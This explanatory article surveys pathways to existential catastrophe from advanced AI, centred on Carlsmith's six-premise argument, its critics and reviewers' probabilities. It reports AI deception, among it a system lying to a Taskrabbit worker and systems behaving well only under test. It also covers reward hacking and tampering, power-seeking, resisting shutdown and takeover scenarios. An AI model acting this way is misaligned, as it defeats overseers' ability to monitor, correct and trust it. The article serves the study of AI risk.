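# Pathways to existential catastrophe from advanced AI, and how threat models compare

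## Existential catastrophe, pathways and threat models

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that the development of advanced AI systems leads to human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Researchers who take this risk seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some expect AI systems with unintended goals to seize control. Others expect people to gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, a series of smaller crises to bring down society, a small group to use AI to take power permanently, or someone to use AI for mass killing. Each causal route from advanced AI to catastrophe is called a pathway.

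The pathways differ in who acts, how quickly things go wrong and what remains afterwards, so two people can give the same percentage for "AI risk" and mean different events.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. In Ord's other cases, people survive, but civilization either collapses and never recovers or continues in a terrible form with little or no value. These cases are existential because they are practically impossible to reverse, a condition called lock-in.

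*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives three reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can matter to a decision. A successor species or a population of machines might also carry on what was valuable about human life, if its members were intelligent and sentient. Finally, the definition would leave out a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, or a world dictatorship that never ends.

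Disempowerment means that humanity loses the ability to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. If AI systems cause this by seizing control from humans, it is a takeover. A permanent dictatorship run by a few people with AI's help could be just as bad, but it would not be a takeover in this sense because some humans would still be in charge.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) separately defends the claim that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The claim needs its own defence because Ord counts new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity", so the loss might be small if the AI systems in charge went on to build a splendid future. Some might expect such a future because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same, correct goals. Carlsmith doubts this, since a program built to lose at chess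 does not start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, as it becomes more intelligent. He thinks disempowerment is very likely to be catastrophic, but he restricts the claim to disempowerment that nobody chose. He would not count it as a disaster if humans one day knowingly decided to share power with conscious and cooperative machines.

### Is a future open if nobody will choose it?

Ord deliberately leaves the word "potential" loose. He says the value of humanity's potential depends on the set of futures open to it, but he doesn't specify how. Carlsmith sees a problem if "open" means merely possible. A totalitarian regime or a group of AI systems that held power permanently could still free everyone tomorrow if it wanted to, so a very good future would remain open, in the same sense that Carlsmith could jump out of a window even though he won't. A permanent tyranny would then destroy no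 potential, and the definition would exclude one of the cases Ord meant it to cover.

The obvious fix is to define an existential catastrophe as a drastic fall in the expected value of the future, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Carlsmith sees a problem with this definition too, because it would count some bad news as an existential catastrophe. For example, the expected value of the future would drop if astronomers announced that the universe was much smaller than they had thought. He leaves the question open and invites readers to substitute their own definition.

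Greaves goes further, using the case of a world dictatorship that has around a 1 percent chance of falling before humanity dies out. She thinks this is plainly an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't count as one if humanity's potential is equated with the best possible future, because that future is still possible. She also rejects defining potential as what humanity could expect if it followed the best available course of action, because this excludes scenarios in which people don't follow it, including permanent dictatorship.

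She prefers expected value, in a form that avoids the bad-news problem. Write V for the expected value of the future on present evidence, V(C) for its expected value if some event C were to happen, and V(X) for its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction below one. To put invented numbers on it, let V be 100, V(X) be 0 and α be 0.8, and let life under the dictatorship be worth nothing. A 1 percent chance of getting back to 100 leaves an expected value of 1. The loss is 99, well over the threshold of 80, so the dictatorship qualifies despite the way out.

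The words "were to happen" in this definition mean that V(C) reflects only what C would cause, not what it would merely reveal. If people discover that the regime they live under is already unshakeable, the discovery is dreadful news, but it is not the catastrophe, because it did not make the regime unshakeable. The same reasoning applies to the small universe.

A vast but brief episode of suffering could lower expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves suggests that one might exclude such episodes by requiring an existential catastrophe to be permanent, as Ord's idea of lock-in already does. Under this requirement, nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred, because they could not be certain that it would last.

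### Threat models

A threat model is a worked-out account of a pathway. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who had recently joined the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk on threat models in February 2021. Its announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), describes a threat model as roughly a story of how we get from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. In his slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides this story into a development model, which explains how people come to build the dangerous AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe.

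An old picture of AI is the utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action with the highest score on some fixed measure of value. Its risk model is that such a system makes plans, and power, resources and its own survival help with almost any plan. But the picture has no development model, an account of how engineers would end up with a utility maximizer. Without one, Shah sees no way to estimate how likely such a system is, and remedies designed for it may not fit any system that people really build.

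Companies build language models trained to fill in missing words, and one can argue about whether continuing to develop them leads to very powerful AI, so the development half of this threat model is well grounded. But nobody knows what to fix unless someone has explained how the resulting system would do catastrophic harm.

Shah's own proposal combines the two. Developers train neural networks on many tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. When the world changes, as in a pandemic, the AI system adapts competently and continues to have large effects, but no longer does what people want. This version at least suggests things to try, such as searching for bad behaviour in unusual situations before release, or having the system fall back on a safe routine when it meets something unfamiliar. In 2021, Shah judged that the field did not yet have compelling models of either half.

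The gap persisted in some of the best-known work. *Threat Model Literature Review*, which members of DeepMind's safety team published in November 2022, faults Carlsmith's argument for lacking a development model, which makes it hard to derive concrete research questions from it. This is a fair complaint from people choosing research projects, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to worry about AI.

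A development model also limits which risk models are believable. The podcast host Robert Wiblin gives an example in his summary of a 2026 interview with Shah. Developers currently run reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks that last a week at most, so the natural prediction is that systems will learn to grab short-term reward rather than acquire ambitious, long-term goals for which seizing power would be useful. That prediction would change if developers began training on year-long tasks.

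### Misalignment and how it arises

A misaligned AI pursues goals its designers did not intend, so an AI can do something bad without being misaligned. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudges a share price. The system was trying to do what its designers wanted, so it was incompetent, not misaligned. He compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, and an incompetent one to an employee who gives a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way to draw the line. Not every misaligned system threatens the whole future. If a flaw in a system's goals leads it to leave a town without electricity during storms, it does real harm without ever trying to gain power.

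Specification gaming is misbehaviour that earned reward in training because the feedback was faulty. Rose Hadshar (2023) describes a standard case in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to maximise its score by driving in circles, crashing repeatedly and setting itself on fire, without ever finishing the race.

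Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the feedback is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competently pursuing an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a video game in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin almost always coincides with reaching the end of the level, so the agent learns to head for the end, and nobody notices the error until the coin is somewhere else.

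Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization differ in whether the training feedback was correct. If the feedback rewarded the bad behaviour, the failure is specification gaming. If the feedback was correct, and the system competently pursues the wrong goal only when circumstances change, the failure is goal misgeneralization. Real cases can mix the two. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

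Hadshar judged in 2023 that the evidence for specification gaming was strong, and some of it came from systems already in use. One healthcare program used predicted costs to estimate how sick patients were, and it underestimated illness in Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. She found no catastrophic case of specification gaming. Examples of goal misgeneralization were few, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves.

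More recent work has mostly strengthened the first half of that picture. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading language models in simple text-based worlds where a visible score differed from a hidden measure of safety. Without any training on these tasks, the models did well on the visible score but failed on safety. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not help, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one. In a test of whether an agent allows interruption, some of the good results came from models misunderstanding the environment. Carlsmith's distinction between goals and competence applies here in reverse, since a lack of competence can make a system look safe.

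The term "specification gaming" is now used more loosely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the behaviour in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and applies the term to how models behave when they are used, whether or not faulty training rewards caused it.

DeepMind's safety team combined a development model and a risk model in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a companion to its literature review. In the development model, advanced AI came from scaling up a neural network and refining it with human ratings of its output, with few further breakthroughs needed. In the risk model, the danger came from a mix of specification gaming and, slightly more, goal misgeneralization.

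### Takeoff, and one AI or many

Takeoff is the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. A fast takeoff takes little calendar time, while a slow one gives people years to watch and react. Carlsmith separates speed from three other features that writers often bundle with it, and progress could be fast without having any of them. A takeoff is discontinuous if it outpaces what past trends would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor far ahead of everyone else. An intelligence explosion is explosive growth driven by AI systems that speed up AI progress.

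Takeoff speed matters mainly because of warning shots, which are smaller failures that alert people to a larger danger while they can still correct it. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first warning shot and a system too capable to contain. It also turns a lead of a few months into a much larger advantage in capability, which makes a single AI system, or its owner, more likely to become dominant.

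Disaster does not require a single dominant AI, though. Carlsmith argues that humans can lose control both in a world with one dominant agent and in a world with many comparable ones, which he calls unipolar and multipolar, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No one person or institution rules the earth, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it. Similarly, many AI systems could compete and bargain among themselves without giving humans a say.

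### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

Many threat models are chains, in which one thing has to happen, then another, then another. Putting a number on a chain takes conditional probability. P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is how likely B is in those cases where A is true. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Suppose a town lies behind a levee. There is a 50 percent chance of a major storm this year. If the storm comes, there is a 40 percent chance that the levee breaks, and if it breaks, a 50 percent chance that the water reaches the town. The chance of a flood by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

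It is easy to forget the word "given" and multiply the overall probability of each step, which makes the result too low. Suppose the levee breaks only in a storm and the town floods only if the levee breaks. Then the overall chance of a break is 20 percent and the overall chance of a flood is 10 percent. Multiplying those two figures by the 50 percent chance of a storm gives 1 percent, a tenth of the right answer. Carlsmith, whose argument is a chain of six premises, warns of a milder form of this mistake, in which people set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened.

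Carlsmith lists two other hazards. The first is that forecasters hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 percent, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Seven steps at 90 percent each give a total of only 48 percent. Using fewer steps doesn't always fix this, because it can hide conditions that must all hold. The second hazard is that the conclusion can come true in a way the chain doesn't include. If a dam upstream could also fail, the town's risk of flooding is at least 10 percent, and he describes his own total as a lower bound for the same reason.

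### When two estimates can be compared

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six from all causes, including one in ten from AI, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020). Carlsmith first estimated the risk from AI at about 5 percent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Ord's figure is about twice Carlsmith's first estimate, but this does not necessarily mean that Ord was twice as worried.

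Ord estimates the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Carlsmith estimates the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned systems that seek power, and he excludes cases where AI empowers the wrong people. Carlsmith's event falls entirely within Ord's, so one person could hold both estimates without contradiction, but could not consistently give Ord's broader event the lower probability.

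Conditions can shift an estimate just as much. Carlsmith's 5 percent accounts for a 35 percent chance that the relevant kind of AI will not be feasible by 2070. Assuming it will be feasible by then, the same beliefs give about 8 percent. Readers can convert between the two figures by multiplying or dividing if they know how likely the forecaster thinks the condition is. Converting between dates requires knowing how the forecaster spreads the risk over the years, and converting between extinction and disempowerment requires knowing how often the forecaster thinks disempowerment ends in everyone's death.

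## Carlsmith's six-premise model of power-seeking AI

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to set out the main argument for worrying about misaligned AI as a chain of premises, so that people who disagreed could say which one they rejected. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The premises refer to APS systems, a class of capable planning systems defined below.

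| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
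| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the estimate of about 5 percent.

Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because it makes a failure much harder to contain. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI agent that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, and might be more intelligent than they are. A misaligned system that did not seek power could also do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already had, and it would not resist being switched off.

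Much of the earlier writing on AI risk featured a system that rapidly improves itself, outpaces every rival and maximizes a utility function. Carlsmith does not assume a very fast takeoff or a single dominant actor, and he tries to avoid relying on utility maximization. His argument still needs agents that have objectives and make plans to achieve them, and he suspects that describing AI systems in these terms is one of the more likely sources of error.

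### Systems that plan and understand power

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, and can more or less fully automate them. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it resisted shutdown, and would use that prediction in its plans.

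AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but isn't an APS system, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it wrote the plan to further some objective of its own. An APS system can consist of several programs. For example, a company could connect one program that generates business plans to others that predict the earnings from each plan and check whether human judges would consider it legal. The whole assembly would be trying to raise earnings, even though no single component would be.

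The 65 percent for the first premise is a 2021 forecast, now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith drew on work by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose model gave more than 65 percent to "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was 2038. A 2017 survey of AI experts was much less useful because the answers depended on the wording. Depending on the phrasing, the median probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30 or 50 percent, while the median for "full automation of labor" by the same year was 3 or 10 percent.

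Planning is the easiest part of the definition to recognise in the systems of 2026. Companies now train systems by reward on tasks lasting up to a week, according to Shah's 2026 interview, and it is hard to see how a system could do well on those without making and carrying out plans. Signs of strategic awareness appeared earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes an AI system that, in early 2023, hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to block bots. When he asked whether he was working for a robot, the system claimed to have a vision impairment. It had some grasp of how he would react to the truth and acted on it, but deceiving one worker takes far less understanding than knowing what power over people in general would bring.

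Advanced capability is harder to judge because Carlsmith doesn't specify which tasks count or how many. DeepMind's safety team objected in *Threat Model Literature Review* that the required capabilities are vague and that agentic planning may be difficult to detect in a complex system. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar to avoid excluding anything dangerous. A system that could hack better than any human expert would qualify if it planned its attacks and understood the value of the access it gained, even if it was poor at everything else and posed no threat to humanity by itself. The arrival of the first APS system would therefore settle the first premise but provide little evidence about the fifth.

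Carlsmith assigns a probability of 80 percent to the second premise, which is about incentives. He uses "incentive" in a broad sense. If people want tables and the only cheap wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, APS systems might be the cheapest way to automate a job, or planning might emerge unexpectedly in a system that its designers trained for something else. But he gives most weight to the usefulness of APS systems. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their consequences in situations that allow little trial and error, and a system that couldn't do this couldn't do much of the most valuable work.

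His remaining 20 percent reflects the poor track record of assuming that machines will need the same abilities humans use for a task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed without much of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need. Collections of narrow systems might likewise handle research and business strategy without such understanding, in which case people would have little reason to build an APS system.

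### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to misaligned behaviour, and practically aligned if it avoids such behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive. He applies the same distinction to power-seeking, and the third premise is about the practical version.

People rely on practical alignment with one another all the time. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who only wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Carlsmith pays him, keeps him out of the company bank account, and can count on the law if Bob steals. But if Bob became a brilliant hacker, it could fail even if he still wanted only money. Practical alignment depends on a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances, so a change in any of these can undo it.

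Designers could work on each of them. To control objectives, they have to overcome specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In a simulation by Ackley and Littman, creatures evolved among trees that hid them from predators and became so attached to the trees that older creatures starved rather than leave. Designers might instead aim for short-term objectives, which leave less time for deception to succeed. But customers will want AI systems to run factories and manage long experiments, and training on tasks with many steps tends to produce longer-term goals.

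Limiting capabilities could help too. A system for curing cancer doesn't need to be good at hacking or persuasion. But Carlsmith expects pressure toward general systems because they adapt better when the work changes. Even a system specialized in biology could design a virus. Designers can also restrict a system's options, such as by keeping it off the internet. But its circumstances can change, and a sophisticated system may notice when it has moved from testing to a setting where it has real influence.

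AI differs from aircraft in ways that make these problems harder to solve. Engineers understand the physics that keeps a plane in the air, but they can train a neural network without understanding how it works. An AI system might also try to look safer than it is, which a plane never does. And the damage from a plane crash stays in one place, while a capable AI system might copy itself and become harder to stop over time, like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

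Carlsmith gives the premise only 40 percent despite these difficulties. He thinks full alignment will be very difficult, but he finds the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge, and strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. The premise is also comparative, so it is false if practical alignment turns out to be manageable or if the misaligned systems are so obviously bad that nobody would want them.

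### Instrumental convergence and its critics

A misaligned system may seek power only as a means to other goals. Under Carlsmith's version of the instrumental convergence hypothesis, if an APS system is less than fully aligned and plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that there are some inputs on which it would seek power in unintended ways. This is because power helps with almost any objective: an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to something it prefers. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Carlsmith lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as useful for many different ends.

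Carlsmith illustrates this with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. This is weak evidence about advanced AI, because the environment was very simple and nobody tried to discourage the behaviour. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system, and one researcher she interviewed put about 60 percent of the weight on conceptual arguments. The case for the risk therefore depends heavily on whether the conceptual argument works.

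Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this tells us what agents will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe must also show that a wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Plenty of people seek some money or influence, but very few want permanent control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

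Misalignment alone is not enough for catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Known cases of misalignment are much milder, and many come from very simple systems. Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would take their instructions as literally as they do in the standard stories. In one story, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

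Carlsmith's report contains a reply to the last point. He expects capable systems to understand what people want, whatever their own objectives are, so the difficulty is getting them to pursue it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands what people want, but weaker evidence of how a model would act on a real task. In the 2026 experiments with text-based worlds described earlier, leading models scored well on the visible measure but failed the hidden measure of safety. This reply explains how a severely misaligned model could still give good answers, but it gives no reason to expect severe misalignment rather than the green-tea kind.

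Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree more directly about human restraint. Carlsmith says that few people devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too small for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He takes this to show that people seek power when it is easy enough to get. Thorstad's bank robbery is meant to be easy too, since he assumes he would get away with it, but he still wouldn't do it. The disagreement depends on whether an AI system's other values would restrain it in the same way, which can't be settled by showing that power is useful.

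Thorstad's demand for "a wide range" of agents is stronger than Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires only that some deployed systems seek power. The range matters more for the fifth premise, because if most capable systems were well behaved, they could help people deal with the rest. Someone partly persuaded by Thorstad could halve the third and fourth probabilities and leave the others unchanged, which would lower the overall probability from 5.1 to 1.3 percent.

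Some researchers have tried to establish the link between goals and power mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues treat power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states, and aim to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. In a separate paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines Turner's model and one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, and argues that such theorems also fall short of the catastrophic claim.

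In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask how an agent with random basic desires would behave. He finds that rationality still biases such an agent toward some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. The bias toward preserving desires supports one item on Bostrom's list. The bias against chance could encourage or discourage an attempt to overthrow humanity, since the attempt would be a gamble, but so would leaving the agent's future in human hands.

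Others dispute even the claim about keeping desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal that it has. One response, on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that developers may well build agents that protect their goals anyway. Such an agent would try to maximise something like

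E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)],

the expected sum of the values of all future states sₜ, where V₀ stands for the values it holds now. It would resist a change of values because the changed agent would probably do worse by its present standards. This leaves the philosophical point intact but removes much of the comfort, because the danger depends on what people build and not on what rationality requires.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also objects that anyone who says survival promotes most goals must explain what promoting a goal means. It could mean making the goal more likely, or it could depend on how well the action and the goal fit together. The paper finds that neither account supports the dangerous version of instrumental convergence.

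The DeepMind reviewers' complaint that the report lacks a development model matters most here. They also say that Carlsmith ignores recent progress in machine learning and barely discusses whether APS systems would seek power by default. The last charge is a little unfair, since he spends several pages on the question, but he writes mostly about what a planner would have reason to do and much less about what training would produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggests that enough reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods would produce misaligned agents by selecting for them. Its author had earlier given this route a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic. On this view, the risk depends mostly on whether the training tasks are long enough to reward gathering resources and power. Researchers can check this, so it is a better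 place to look for evidence than the usefulness of power in the abstract.

### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Developers have good reasons not to release a system that will turn against them. Customers don't want a house-cleaning robot that kills their cat, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had direct costs of about $20 billion. Carlsmith therefore worries less about systems that misbehave in obvious ways than about systems so useful that people find it hard not to use them.

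Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than any human. The scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and plan winning election campaigns. When a pandemic arrives, people face strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Politicians and companies that refuse the chimps' help lose to those that accept it. As people give the chimps more and more to do, the chimps get chances to take power for themselves, even if everyone knew from the start that this might happen.

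Competition adds to the pressure. A company that deploys a risky system keeps the profit, while most of the risk falls on other people, as with carbon emissions. Safety work takes time, so a developer that fears being overtaken may do less of it, and its rivals may then cut back too. As more organisations become able to build APS systems, the chance grows that at least one of them will be careless or overconfident. Carlsmith doesn't think any of this is inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first, but they haven't abandoned safety, perhaps because of regulation, legal liability and market forces.

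Deception could make a dangerous system look safe. A system with long-term objectives has a reason to behave well during testing, whatever those objectives are, because deployment would give it influence in the world. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that the system is safe. Carlsmith expects early attempts at deception to be crude, like children's lies, but catching these is poor preparation for catching deception by systems much more intelligent than humans.

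Something similar can happen without any intention to deceive. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too quickly, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. When he randomised the test conditions, they evolved to pass some of the time by chance. Even so, Carlsmith isn't sure that deliberate deception will be common in advanced AI. It requires a system that has longer-term goals, gains enough from deployment and doesn't get caught, when people will be looking for deception.

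If misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy exist, Carlsmith estimates a 65 percent chance that they cause at least $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He doesn't go higher because he hopes people would learn from smaller failures first, the systems might be too limited to do that much damage, and people try hard to avoid mistakes this expensive.

### Warning shots and correction

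Carlsmith expects warning shots, because weaker systems are easier to catch misbehaving. An early system might lie to its developers, break out of a test environment or take computing resources without permission, and he thinks this should alarm people.

But a warning does not provide a solution. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what will get them caught, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained, and developers could mistake this for progress. Some would carry on anyway, for profit or because they thought the risk was small. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem when he wrote.

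If a deployed system starts to seek power, the outcome depends on whether people can correct it, meaning notice what it is doing and stop it. Carlsmith sees many obstacles for the AI. A system that outperforms the best human expert would not necessarily outperform a large organisation with good technology, including well-behaved AI systems. It would need computing power, money and either automated factories or human helpers, and some of these are hard to acquire secretly. A chip factory, for example, costs billions of dollars. Different misaligned systems might also obstruct each other.

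Serious accidents could also provoke strong reactions. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after a few accidents, probably by more than was sensible, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith thinks a bad enough failure could lead to similar bans on some AI systems, even if such bans look unrealistic beforehand.

Correction could fail in a fast takeoff, but slow progress could also end badly if nobody found a way to make powerful systems safe without too much added expense or lost performance. This burden, known as the alignment tax, would put cautious developers at a disadvantage against reckless ones. Some systems might behave well for years and seek power only after other failures had weakened society. Humans might end up sharing power with AI systems they could no longer remove, but Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last, since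 the systems would still have reasons to seek more power.

Carlsmith puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 40 percent, given that the earlier premises hold, including the trillion dollars of damage. He thinks the situation would look dire by then, but that much damage is still very far from the loss of all human control.

### How firm the numbers are

Carlsmith describes his estimates as unstable. When he enters low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranges from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. The overall probability is the product of six uncertain numbers, so moderate changes in the same direction combine into a large one.

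Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to check whether the number of steps was distorting the result. The premises are that APS systems become feasible (65 percent), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look worth deploying (35 percent), and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is again about 5 percent. He gives the middle premise 35 instead of 40 percent because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying without them. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

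Carlsmith has two broader doubts. The argument describes a very specific future, and he has a general sense that such predictions usually turn out wrong. He also discusses the subject mostly with people who became his friends and colleagues partly because they worry about it.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, such as a system escaping before anyone chose to deploy it, or someone building one out of scientific curiosity. He adds nothing for cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. An estimate of the total risk from AI would have to include those separately.

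### Carlsmith's later views

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent but didn't say which premises' probabilities he had changed. Raising both of the 40 percent probabilities to 57 percent would be enough, so the new estimate doesn't require a dramatic change to any single premise.

In 2025, Carlsmith published a version of the argument that still has all six premises and still refers to 2070. Thorstad takes his statement of the argument from this version. Carlsmith has also begun a series of essays called "How do we solve the alignment problem?" In the first, he defines solving the problem as building fully superintelligent AI agents and safely obtaining the main benefits of their abilities, without losing control of them. In 2021 he had avoided superintelligence as a threshold because he thought weaker systems could already be dangerous, so a solution in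 the newer sense covers a harder case than his original argument needs. In the second essay, he considers when this problem needs solving at all and gives three sets of conditions.

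## How reviewers and forecasters changed Carlsmith's estimates

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report and gave their own probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough figures, meant only to give a loose sense of how each reviewer saw the premises. Their overall probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned, power-seeking AI range from 0.00002 percent, about one in five million, to more than 77 percent. The table shows seven of the reviews alongside Carlsmith's own figures.

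| Reviewer | 1. APS systems feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
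| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

The stated totals don't always equal the product of the six figures. Soares's six figures are quick guesses, and his total comes from a three-step version of the argument.

### Where the reviewers disagree

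Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but his overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expects APS systems to arrive later. He also thinks people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, good cybersecurity and control over computing power, unless capabilities jump suddenly or many systems keep up a deception together. Even if correction failed, he thinks the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than ours.

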